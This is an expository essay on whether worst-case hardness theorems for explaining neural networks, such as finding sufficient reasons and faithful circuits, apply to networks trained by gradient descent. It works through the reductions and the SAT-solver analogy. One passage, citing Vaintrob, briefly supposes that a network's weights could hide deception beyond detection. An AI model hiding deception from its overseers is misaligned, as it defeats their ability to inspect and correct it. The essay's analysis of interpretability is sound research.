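# Do worst-case hardness results about explanation apply to networks trained by gradient descent?

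## Trained networks, short explanations, and the cost of finding them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set by a training procedure rather than on rules written by a programmer. Interpretability research tries to explain why a network gave a particular output and which of its parts produced it. Computer scientists have proved theorems about how much computation finding such explanations requires, and most are discouraging. But these theorems concern networks in general, and it is far from obvious how much they imply about the networks that people actually train.

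### Layers, weights and gradient descent

The simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, is a stack of layers, each made up of a row of units. A unit multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the total. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, x), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative total into zero. Large language models contain blocks of this general kind along with other components, which is one reason *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) starts its analysis with the multilayer perceptron.

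In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues imagine a journal where a machine-learning system accepts or rejects papers. A network small enough to work through by hand could make this decision from four inputs, each 1 if true and 0 if false: the paper runs over ten pages, its font is under 11 points, its motivation is weak, and it cites nothing from the journal. Hidden unit A computes max(0, pages + font − 1), which is 1 if the paper is too long and its font is too small, and 0 otherwise. Hidden unit B does the same for motivation and citations. The output unit adds A and B, subtracts 1, and gives "reject" if the total is zero or more. So the network rejects a paper whenever A or B is 1.

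A person picked those weights, but in practice gradient descent sets them. The procedure starts from random weights, runs the network on examples with known answers, and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. It then uses calculus to find the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It moves every weight a small step against its slope and repeats the cycle, often a great many times.

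If a network has a single weight w, an input of 2 and a correct answer of 6, its output is 2w, its loss can be (2w − 6)², and the slope of the loss is 4(2w − 6). At w = 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 2.6 and the loss drops to 0.64. In the largest networks, training adjusts billions of weights this way at once. A hard yes-or-no output has no useful slope, so training uses a smooth function instead. The usual loss doesn't measure how easy the finished network will be to explain.

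### Sufficient reasons and circuits

Suppose the journal's network rejects a paper that is too long, uses small print, is well motivated, and doesn't cite the journal. If the author asks why, a complete answer is that the paper has more than ten pages and a font under 11 points, and nothing else about it matters. Those two features form a sufficient reason, which is a set of input features whose values fix the network's output whatever the other features are. All four features together are trivially a sufficient reason too, but a useless one. Researchers usually want the smallest sufficient reason, because a shorter one shows that more of the input was irrelevant.

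Interpretability researchers explain a network's behaviour by proposing a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they think produces it. To test the circuit, they switch off the units outside it, in the simplest version by setting their outputs to zero, and check whether the network still produces the behaviour. If it does, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on the inputs they tested, and is called faithful on those inputs. The search for circuits is motivated by what Adolfi and colleagues call the circuit hypothesis, the idea that a network may implement each of its capabilities in some small subnetwork.

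For the rejected paper above, unit A and the output unit form a faithful circuit, since B contributed nothing. But if the input is a short paper in normal print with weak motivation and no citations, the full network rejects it because of B, while the circuit, which omits B, accepts it. Faithfulness is therefore relative to a set of inputs. A local explanation holds only for given inputs, while a global one holds for every possible input. In this network, the only globally faithful circuit is the whole network.

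### Whether an explanation exists, what finding it costs, what checking it costs

Whether a network has a short explanation, whether we could find it, and whether we would recognize it if we saw it are separate questions. For example, a padlock's combination is short and easy to check, but it can take a long time to find.

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits each opens with a six-digit combination, so its description length (the length of the shortest adequate answer) is tiny. Checking a proposed combination takes one tug, but finding the right one by trial can take a million.

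However, checking an answer is not always quick. Suppose the padlock is old and worn, it stands open, and the owner has noticed that some of its six dials no longer make any difference. The owner wants to know which three dials are holding it open. The answer is again short, but to check that a given three are enough, the owner has to leave them where they are and try all 1,000 settings of the other three, looking for one that locks the shackle. There are 20 ways to choose three dials out of six, so the whole search takes at most 20,000 tugs, or an afternoon or two. If the owner instead had to find thirty such dials out of sixty, there would be about 10¹⁷ choices, and each would take 10³⁰ tugs to check.

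A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values fix the network's output, whatever values the other features take. To confirm by brute force that ten out of 300 yes-or-no features are sufficient, one would have to try all 2²⁹⁰ ways of filling in the rest. A circuit that only has to be faithful on one known input is much easier to check, because one can switch off the other units, run the network once, and compare the outputs. A global circuit has the same problem as a sufficient reason, because it has to be checked across every input.

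The hardness theorems cover algorithms that have a network's full list of weights and can use it in any way. Even with that access, the theorems rule out an efficient method that works for every network. They leave open whether some networks have an internal structure that an algorithm could use to find explanations without a brute-force search.

Proving that an answer is the *smallest* takes further work. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 Swedish places in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could check that length by adding up the distances. By June of that year researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, but they did not prove that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest until May 2004, after the equivalent of some 85 years of processing on one computer.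 Similarly, someone who has a faithful circuit with forty units may well have the smallest one, but they can't tell from the circuit itself.

### NP, the level above it, and the worst case

Complexity theory defines efficiency by how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 1,000, n² is a million, while 2ⁿ has 302 digits. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be solved in polynomial time.

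NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as examples. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), uses the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking the friendships among 300 given names is quick, but nobody knows a way to find the names that is significantly faster than going through all the groups. The question "Is there a circuit of at most forty units that is faithful on this one input?" is also in NP, because the circuit is the proof and one run checks it.

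A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for all of them. To show that a new problem is NP-hard, researchers take one already known to be NP-hard, such as the 300 friends problem, and give a quick method for turning any case of it into a case of the new problem with the same answer.

For the worn padlock, the question is whether there is a choice of thirty dials such that the lock stays open at *every* setting of the others. This seems to be harder than the problems in NP, because naming the thirty dials does not give anyone a quick way to check them. Problems with a "for every" nested inside a "there is" make up the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ2p. Barceló and colleagues define this class as the problems NP could solve with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP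 question in a single step. Most theorists believe that Σ2p is strictly harder than NP, and the problem of finding a smallest sufficient reason for a ReLU network is at this level.

Engineers have good software for many NP problems, including programs that verify properties of neural networks. Problems that are hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy are harder to solve with these programs, because that level is above NP. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) explains that if finding a smallest explanation is such a problem, then under the usual assumptions no polynomial number of calls to an NP solver is enough in the worst case.

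An instance of a computational problem is one particular input, here a network together with the question asked about it. A problem is hard "in the worst case" if no efficient algorithm answers correctly on every instance. This is a property of the whole infinite collection of instances, so it makes no sense to call a single network NP-hard, and a great many instances of a hard problem can be easy. The Swedish tour was a huge instance of an NP-hard problem, and researchers solved it exactly.

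Training is a closer example. Froese and Hertrich proved that training ReLU networks is NP-hard even when the number of input dimensions is fixed, a result cited in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026). People still train ReLU networks every day, partly because they settle for good weights rather than the best ones. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) argues that the hardness of training does not make every practical case hard, but that the mere existence of suitable weights is no general reason to expect a procedure to find them. This seems right, and both points apply to explanations too. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their own framework.

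### The assumption underneath

If P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, no polynomial-time algorithm solves these explanation problems on every instance. If P = NP, even finding a smallest sufficient reason takes only polynomial time, because every problem in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would then have a polynomial-time algorithm, though it might still be too slow to use.

P versus NP was still open in December 2026, although AI systems had settled a long list of famous conjectures that year. Writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. He believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

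Two questions related to P versus NP were settled in the autumn. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of satisfying a list of three-way either-or conditions on n variables, takes time at least 2 to the power cn for some constant c > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the new algorithm reduces the exponent to the order of n·log log n/√(log n). This is a real improvement on cn, but still far above the order of log n needed for polynomial time. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computing certain polynomials using only addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof leaves P versus NP open because its techniques don't apply to computation in general.

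Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that his confidence in P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the October result and rose to 96% after the November one.

Some of the finer-grained theorems in Adolfi and colleagues' paper assume a second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. The conjecture is roughly that, for certain problems, the computation required grows very quickly with the size of the input even when some other quantity, such as the number of units in the circuit, is small. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this conjecture, but the hypothesis no longer stands, so it can't be used to support the conjecture. The conjecture has not been refuted, though, and the plain NP-hardness results don't depend on it.

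Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not settle the practical question, because, as Fortnow points out, there could still be methods that work on the problems people care about.

Some researchers expect explanations of trained networks to be easier to find than the worst-case results suggest, because gradient descent leaves structure in a network that a search for explanations can exploit. Others, including Adolfi and colleagues, hold that the hardness also occurs in trained networks, and that experiments with current circuit-finding methods already provide some evidence of this.

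## What the hardness theorems prove

Neither side disputes the theorems, but their implications vary because the difficulty of finding an explanation depends on the kind of model, the kind of explanation, and how small the explanation has to be.

### Sufficient reasons in three kinds of model

People often say that linear models and decision trees are easier to interpret than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues made this precise by working out how hard it is, for each kind of model, to answer several questions about the model's output on one input. Each input is a list of features that are 0 or 1. Their linear model is the perceptron, a network with no hidden layers, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of the features plus a bias is zero or more. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches an answer.

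| Question about one input | Perceptron | Decision tree | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | polynomial | NP-complete | Σ2p-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give output 1? | #P-complete | polynomial | #P-complete |

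A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. The class coNP is like NP, except that the "no" answers, rather than the "yes" answers, have short proofs. #P is the class of problems where the task is to count the solutions to an NP problem, and most theorists think it is harder than Σ2p.

For a perceptron, the smallest sufficient reason can be found by sorting. Suppose the weights are 5, 3, 2 and 1, the bias is −6, and every feature is 1. The total is 5, so the output is 1. Fixing only the first feature isn't enough, because the total drops to −1 if the other three become 0. Fixing the first two keeps the total at 2 or more, so they are a sufficient reason, and no single feature is enough. This method always works because each feature's contribution to the total doesn't depend on the other features.

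Features in a decision tree depend on one another, so sorting fails. It is still easy to check a proposed reason by following every branch that agrees with the fixed features and seeing whether they all end in the same answer. Choosing which features to fix is hard.

In a network with hidden layers, even checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason is hard. A ReLU unit can act as a NOT gate by computing max(0, 1 − x), or as an AND gate by computing max(0, x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)), and any logical formula can be built from these two gates. So every formula has a matching network of roughly the same size. The empty set is a sufficient reason for such a network exactly when the formula has the same value under every assignment of its variables, and nobody knows a fast way to check that in general. Finding the smallest sufficient reason also requires a search.

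The hardness results for multilayer perceptrons hold even for a small, fixed number of layers, so making networks shallow doesn't remove the hardness. However, Barceló and colleagues show that the smallest-change question is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, if the weights have limited precision and a further conjecture about complexity classes holds.

### A network whose smallest reason is a vertex cover

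One family of networks shows where the difficulty comes from. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. For example, if the edges are museum corridors and the vertices are the junctions between them, guards standing at the junctions in a vertex cover can see every corridor. Finding the smallest vertex cover of a graph is NP-hard.

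Any graph can be turned into a network with one hidden layer. Each vertex v gets an input feature x_v, which is 0 or 1. Each edge between vertices u and v gets a hidden unit that computes

max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v).

This unit outputs 1 if both ends of its edge are 0, and 0 otherwise. The output unit sums the hidden units and outputs 1 if the sum is less than 1/2. So the network outputs 1 exactly when every edge has at least one end with the value 1.

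When every feature is 1, all the hidden units are at 0 and the network outputs 1. Which sets of features are sufficient reasons for that output?

Suppose neither end of some edge is in a set S. Then the features for both ends are free to change. If both become 0, the hidden unit for that edge outputs 1, the sum is at least 1, and the network's output flips to 0, so S is not a sufficient reason.

Suppose instead that S includes at least one end of every edge. Then every hidden unit has an input that stays at 1, which holds the unit at 0 whatever values the other features have. The output can't change, so S is a sufficient reason.

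The sufficient reasons for this input are therefore exactly the vertex covers of the graph, and the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest vertex cover. For a triangle, the smallest sufficient reason has two features. One feature is not enough, because both ends of the edge between the other two vertices can change to 0, but any two vertices touch all three edges. For a cycle of five vertices, the smallest sufficient reason has three features. Each vertex touches two edges, so two vertices touch at most four of the five, while vertices 1, 3 and 4 touch them all.

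Building the network takes one pass through the list of edges, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding smallest sufficient reasons would also find smallest vertex covers, and P would equal NP. Barceló and colleagues use the same function to show that the smallest-change question is hard, starting from the all-zeros input. Adolfi and colleagues use a different construction to prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

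These networks don't establish hardness at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, because checking a reason for the all-ones input is easy. Turning features off can only push the output towards 0, so it is enough to set all the free features to 0 and run the network once. To prove Σ2p-hardness, Barceló and colleagues need networks for which the check is also hard.

Very short reasons are also easy to find in this family. At least one end of every edge has to be in the set, so an algorithm can pick any edge that the set doesn't touch yet, try adding each end, and repeat. If the reason may have at most k features, the algorithm explores at most 2ᵏ branches, however many features the network has. For k = 10, that is only 1,024 branches. So the vertex-cover networks are hard to explain only when their smallest explanations are fairly long.

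### Circuits that are short and still hard to find

That workaround isn't available for circuits in general. Adolfi and colleagues ask whether, for a given network, input and number u, some circuit of at most u units produces the same output as the full network on that input. They prove that this local version is NP-complete, so one can at least translate it into a logic problem and use existing solvers. The global version, where the circuit has to match the network on every input, is Σ2p-complete.

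Their proof that the local version is hard uses cliques. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every two of them, like Fortnow's 300 mutual friends. Given a graph and a number k, they build a network of four layers:

- a single input unit
- one unit for each vertex, which copies the input
- one unit for each edge, which adds its two vertex units and subtracts 1
- an output unit, which gives 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge units are active

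There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k vertices. When the input is 1, every vertex unit and edge unit outputs 1, and the network outputs 1 if the graph has enough edges.

Now suppose a circuit may have at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 units. It needs the input unit, the output unit, and at least k(k − 1)/2 edge units. An edge unit works only if the circuit also contains both of its vertex units, and that many edges touch at least k vertices. These minimums add up to the limit, so the circuit must contain exactly k vertex units, with an edge between every two of those vertices. Such a circuit exists if and only if the graph has a clique of size k.

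For k = 3, the limit is eight units. If the graph is a square, any three of its edges touch all four vertices, so the smallest faithful circuit has nine units and the answer is no. Adding a diagonal creates a triangle, and the answer becomes yes. The question about 300 mutual friends becomes whether there is a faithful circuit of at most 45,152 units.

In this construction the network has only four layers, one input, one output, and weights of 0 or 1, and the size of the circuit depends only on k, so keeping those quantities small doesn't help. The exact result is stated in terms of fixed-parameter tractability. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where n is the input size, f can be any function of k, and c doesn't depend on k. Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable, with f(k) = 2ᵏ. Clique is W[1]-hard, meaning that it has no such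 algorithm unless the conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] is false. Checking every group of ten vertices in a graph with 1,000 vertices means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. Faster methods are known, but their running times still include a power of n that grows with k.

A clique of ten vertices corresponds to a circuit of 57 units. So even if we knew that a large network had a faithful circuit of only 57 units, we would have no generally efficient way to find it. The problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable if the total number of units is small, or if depth and width are both small, but the algorithm in those cases simply tries every subset of units.

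The hardness proof for global circuits uses networks that output 1 on every possible input. Someone who knew this could describe a network's behaviour in a few words and explain its outputs without citing any feature of the input. Yet finding the smallest circuit that always outputs 1 is as hard as any problem in Σ2p. The theorem therefore shows that picking out a small set of working parts can be hard even when the network's behaviour is trivial to state. This matters to interpretability researchers, who usually want both the parts and a description of the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour itself is hard to describe briefly.

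Adolfi and colleagues find the same pattern for several related questions. It is NP-hard to find the smallest set of units whose removal changes the output, or the smallest set whose activity, when copied over from one input, is enough to reproduce that input's output. But it is easy to list the units that respond strongly to every input in one collection and weakly to every input in another, because one can run the network on all the inputs and check each unit. The hard questions all involve choosing a combination of units, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of units.

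### Settling for less than the smallest

Adolfi and colleagues show that it is hard to guarantee even a sufficient circuit slightly larger than the smallest, which a researcher might reasonably accept. Unless P = NP, the problem has no polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning a method that can get within any chosen margin of the smallest size, such as 10 or 1 per cent, in polynomial time for each margin. A polynomial-time algorithm that always gets within some fixed factor, such as two, could still exist.

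Their result for sufficient reasons is stronger. In the vertex-cover networks, a simple algorithm finds a sufficient reason within a factor of two of the minimum size by repeatedly adding both ends of an edge that the set doesn't touch yet. But if FPT ≠ W[1], no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant factor across all networks.

The most extreme result concerns counterfactual explanations, which are changes to the input that would have produced a different output. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) scores a counterfactual by how far the new output is from the desired one, plus a penalty for the size of the change. It proves that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a score within a factor of 2 to the power p(n) of the best, for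 any polynomial p, unless P = NP. The factor can be this large because it may be hard to find any change that works. Finding a sufficient reason doesn't pose this problem, because the full input is always one. The theorem doesn't cover sufficient reasons or circuits. Artelt and colleagues note that heuristics often find useful counterfactuals, and they call for more work on average cases.

Adolfi and colleagues sketch an argument that, under some further conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm solves their hard problems correctly on all but a small number of instances. This would not settle the question about trained networks, because the "small number" is a count, not a percentage, and the number of possible networks of a given size is exponentially large. An algorithm that failed on one network in a million would make too many mistakes to meet the definition, but it might still be extremely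 useful.

Another option is to ask for a weaker kind of minimality. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four kinds in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. The network outputs the XOR of the six nodes, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| 6 | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

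Nodes 2 and 3 cancel out, as do nodes 4 and 5, so the output is always x₂. A set of nodes is a globally faithful circuit if the XOR of its members is x₂ for every input.

The weakest kind is a quasi-minimal circuit, which is faithful and contains at least one known node whose removal makes it unfaithful. All six nodes together qualify, because without node 1 the output is always 0. But node 6 has no effect on the output, so a quasi-minimal circuit can include unnecessary nodes.

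Removing any single node from a locally minimal circuit makes it unfaithful. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form such a circuit. Removing only node 1 makes the result always 0, and removing only node 2 or only node 3 makes it x₁ XOR x₂. However, removing nodes 2 and 3 together leaves node 1, which is faithful by itself.

In a subset-minimal, or irreducible, circuit, no node or group of nodes can be removed. Nodes 2 and 4 form such a circuit, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) is x₂, and neither node is enough alone. A cardinally minimal circuit has as few nodes as possible, which in this network means node 1 alone.

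The circuit of nodes 2 and 4 is irreducible, but it is a worse explanation than node 1. It could easily mislead someone because it reads x₁ and then cancels it, even though x₁ has no effect on the network's output.

A sufficient reason is locally minimal exactly when it is irreducible. It stays sufficient when more features are fixed, so if a whole group of features can be dropped, any single member of that group can be dropped on its own. This equivalence does not hold for circuits, because adding a unit to a working circuit can break it.

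Adolfi and colleagues give a simple algorithm that finds a quasi-minimal local circuit in polynomial time. It puts the units in any order and looks for a point where the behaviour survives with the first j units off but fails when the next unit is also switched off. Such a point must exist, because the network produces the behaviour with no units off and doesn't with all of them off. The algorithm starts by switching off the first half of the units and running the network. If the behaviour survives, it tries switching off more units, and if not, fewer, halving the remaining range each time until it finds the point. The units still on when the first j are off form the circuit, and switching off the next unit is known to break the behaviour.

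For a network with a million units this takes about 20 runs, but an unlucky order can stop the search almost immediately, leaving a "circuit" that contains nearly the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find an irreducible circuit when its size doesn't matter, a problem that lies between this easy one and the hard one of finding the smallest circuit.

### Restricting the inputs

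One objection to sufficient reasons is that they must hold even on irrelevant inputs. If a classifier distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, a sufficient reason for "0" must hold even when the other pixels make the image look like a cat. Perhaps the hardness comes from these irrelevant inputs.

*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) addresses this by adding a detector, a second model that marks each input as realistic or not. A set of features is then a sufficient reason if fixing those features keeps the output the same on every input the detector accepts. This makes the explanations more sensible, but generally not easier to find. Amir and colleagues prove that the complexity of explaining the detector dominates the complexity of the whole task. Finding an irreducible sufficient reason for a decision tree normally takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-hard when the detector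 is a neural network. The survey by Artelt and colleagues lists an even bigger jump for perceptrons, where finding the smallest sufficient reason goes from polynomial time to Σ2p-complete.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for finding global sufficient reasons for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. The paper replaces the space of possible inputs with a fixed, finite dataset, and relaxes the definition so that a reason only has to preserve the output with some chosen probability, on average over the dataset. The method starts with all the features, repeatedly drops the one whose loss reduces this average least, and stops when any further drop would take the average below the threshold. Adding a feature never lowers the average, so the result is irreducible.

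The same approach fails for a single input, because adding a feature can lower the probability. Finding an irreducible explanation of one output is still NP-hard for neural networks. For finding the smallest explanation, Bassan and colleagues rule out any bounded approximation guarantee, even when the dataset contains a single point. This reverses the order for circuits, where the global problem is harder than the local one. But "global" here means an average over a list of examples, which is much weaker than agreement on every possible input.

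The hardness results in both papers cover every network one could write down, including networks that no training run would ever produce. Restricting the inputs does not exclude these networks, which can be hard to explain even on ordinary inputs.

### Families of networks and single networks

All of these theorems are about infinite families of instances, not single networks. For any fixed network and question, some trivial program prints the right answer immediately, even if nobody knows which program it is.

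The theorems also don't establish how large a network must be before finding circuits takes too long. P ≠ NP doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds them in 1.0001ⁿ steps, where n is the number of units. That running time is exponential, but it would be only about 22,000 steps for a network with 100,000 units. For a network with a million units, it would be more than 10⁴³ steps.

A hard family can have easy subfamilies. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ2p-complete for multilayer perceptrons in general, but for perceptrons, which are multilayer perceptrons with no hidden layers, one can do it by sorting. The vertex-cover networks also have an easy subfamily, built from graphs whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, such as a cycle of six. A well-known polynomial-time algorithm finds the smallest vertex cover in these graphs, so the networks are easy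 to explain, even though they have the same kinds of units and the same weights as the others.

The hard networks in the proofs have hand-chosen weights that encode a graph or a formula. The proofs show that these networks exist, but they don't involve training. Applying the theorems to trained networks would require knowing which subfamily of networks gradient descent produces as the tasks and networks get larger.

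## The two arguments, premise by premise

Whether people dismiss the hardness theorems or treat them as a warning, they have to guess which networks gradient descent produces. Writing out the premises of each argument shows where it depends on such a guess.

### Why the theorems might not matter

The case for setting the theorems aside has five premises:

1. The theorems are about every network that one could write down.
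2. Training produces only some of these networks.
3. The networks that training produces have some structure in common.
4. An algorithm that researchers have, or could find, uses this structure to find explanations efficiently.
5. Those explanations answer the questions that people care about.

The first two premises are true, but they don't show that trained networks are easy to explain, because a small collection of networks can be as hard to explain as the whole. The networks that Adolfi and colleagues built from cliques are a tiny fraction of all networks and are very orderly, with exactly four layers and weights of 0 or 1, yet finding their smallest circuits is still NP-hard. To escape the hardness results, trained networks must also have exploitable structure, a property of a family of networks that lets a stated algorithm find explanations efficiently.

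Dmitry Vaintrob, in *against blanket arguments against interpretability*, defends something close to the first three premises. He is writing about deception, and he grants that a network's weights could in principle hide it too well for anyone to detect. But he thinks the algorithms that networks learn are "special and in particular not-maximally-cryptographic", a term he admits is vague. He compares them to ordinary software. Some things are impossible to prove about programs in general, but engineers formally verify real code, including versions of the Linux kernel.

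This comparison is probably weaker than it looks, because programmers write code that other programmers have to read, while the usual training loss doesn't reward a network for being readable.

Vaintrob also names two properties that trained networks might share, modularity and scale separation. An engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand from its beams and joints without knowing the crystal structure of the steel. If networks are similar, researchers could study their large-scale behaviour without tracing every neuron. Vaintrob considers this story plausible, but he doesn't think any of his stories is more than 50% likely. A plausible story is enough to rebut the view that interpretability can't work, which is his aim, but it isn't enough to set the theorems aside.

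The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, is optimistic about a different task, estimating a network's average output from its structure. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), it expects its algorithms for this task to do much better on trained networks than the worst-case bounds it will be able to prove. The explanations these algorithms use could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a person, so ARC could be right about the algorithms even if no one can find a small circuit.

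A shorter argument does not rely on the structure. In *Interactive Classification 5*, Wäldchen discusses small sets of features that fix a network's output with high probability. He and his colleagues had proved that, in the worst case, no efficient method can guarantee a set much smaller than the trivial one, the whole input. He argues that this complexity "can be ignored" because one can pick a set with a heuristic (a method without guarantees) and then check whether it works. People already train networks this way, using gradient descent to find weights and fresh data to test whether those weights are good.

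This is good practical advice when a check exists. Sampling can show that a set of features usually determines the output, but it can't rule out a much smaller set that does the same. It also doesn't help when the heuristic returns nothing useful.

Wäldchen also describes a result by Blanc, Lange and Tan showing that the choice of input matters as well as the choice of network. For a random input, an efficient algorithm finds a set of this kind with high probability. The set's size is at most polynomial in the size of the smallest one, but Wäldchen says this polynomial grows so quickly that the method is unusable unless the smallest set is orders of magnitude smaller than the input.

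### Why the hardness might persist

The opposing argument has three premises:

1. Nobody has characterised a structure in trained networks that makes their explanations easy to find.
2. When researchers run heuristics on real networks, they often get circuits that are unfaithful, larger than necessary, or in conflict with one another.
3. These are the results one would expect if finding circuits were hard in real networks too.

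Adolfi and colleagues make this argument carefully. They allow that some trained networks may have internal structure that is "benevolent" to circuit searches, in which case general-purpose heuristics might work well, but they say that the evidence so far "speaks against this". They also recommend characterising any such structure so that people can design algorithms around it. Earlier, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham criticised the assumption that networks must be easy to study because researchers can see and change every weight. They concluded that efficient methods would have to draw on extra knowledge about the problem's structure, or on restrictions to the architecture.

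Their main example is an automated method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023. It goes through a network's components and removes each one that has little effect on the behaviour. The method runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues think it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, such as finding a minimal circuit. But they consider it well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which need only one component known to be essential. They think this explains both its interesting and its disappointing results. Its circuits may fail on new inputs because it can't achieve global faithfulness, they may include unnecessary components because quasi-minimal circuits can, and its performance varies a lot between tasks and settings.

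The trouble is that a simple heuristic can produce all of these symptoms on easy problems too.

If the graph in a vertex-cover network is a star, with one central vertex joined to each of 100 others, the smallest sufficient reason is the central vertex alone. A method that drops features one at a time and happens to drop the centre first can't drop anything else, so it ends up with 100 features instead of one. Star graphs belong to the easy subfamily, so this bad result comes from the order in which the method dropped the features, not from the hardness of the problem.

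Two methods can also return conflicting circuits without either being wrong. In the six-node network of Hadad, Katz and Bassan, node 1 alone is a faithful circuit, and so are nodes 2 and 4 together, so each method could return a different one. A method that tests only a sample of inputs does not solve the global problem, so the failure of its circuits on new inputs would be unsurprising even if the global problem were easy.

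So the third premise is true but weak. Hardness would lead to results like these, but so would crude methods applied to easy networks. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world complexity, but that doesn't follow from the theorems alone. They also make the more modest claim that worst-case analysis is a sensible starting point when so little is known about trained networks. That seems right to me, but it isn't evidence that trained networks are hard to explain.

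### How SAT solvers turned out to work

Computer scientists have faced this kind of dispute before. SAT, which is like 3-SAT but allows either-or conditions of any length, is NP-complete. Yet Vardi (2010) reported that solvers widely used in industry routinely handled instances with more than a million variables, while no solver could handle certain instances with a few hundred. Practitioners dismissed the small, hard instances as artificial. Vardi added that no good theory explained why the industrial instances were so manageable.

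*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of SAT Solvers* (Ganesh and Vardi, 2020) returned to the puzzle, and researchers have proposed many parameters, or measurable quantities of a formula, to explain it. A good parameter should distinguish industrial formulas from deliberately constructed ones, which *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017) notes are often much smaller but still very hard for the same solvers. It should also come with a proof that formulas with the right value are easy.

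Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, review the candidates and find that each falls short:

- Treewidth measures roughly how far a formula's web of connections is from a tree. Formulas with low treewidth are provably easy, but solvers also cope with real formulas whose treewidth is high.
- A backdoor is a set of variables that leaves an easy problem once their values are fixed. Small backdoors come with strong guarantees, but industrial formulas often have large ones, and the size of the backdoor says little about the solver's running time.
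- Community structure means that the variables form loosely connected clusters. Most industrial formulas have it, but there are strong counterexamples to any theory built on it.

Their own proposal, the proofdoor, applies to formulas that have no solution. It splits the formula into chunks, with a summary after each chunk of what the solver has learned so far. An accountant can audit ten years of books in a similar way, one month at a time, carrying forward only the closing balances. Singh and colleagues prove that the formula then has a proof of unsatisfiability whose size is at most of the order of

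n · 3^(w+s) · k · c,

where n is the number of variables, k is the number of chunks, c is the largest number of conditions in a summary, w measures how tangled each chunk is, and s is how many conditions from the previous summary each new one depends on. In a small proofdoor, k and c grow no faster than n, while w and s grow no faster than log n. The whole expression is then at most a fixed power of n. An idealised solver, which always makes good choices about what to try next, can find such a proof in polynomial time.

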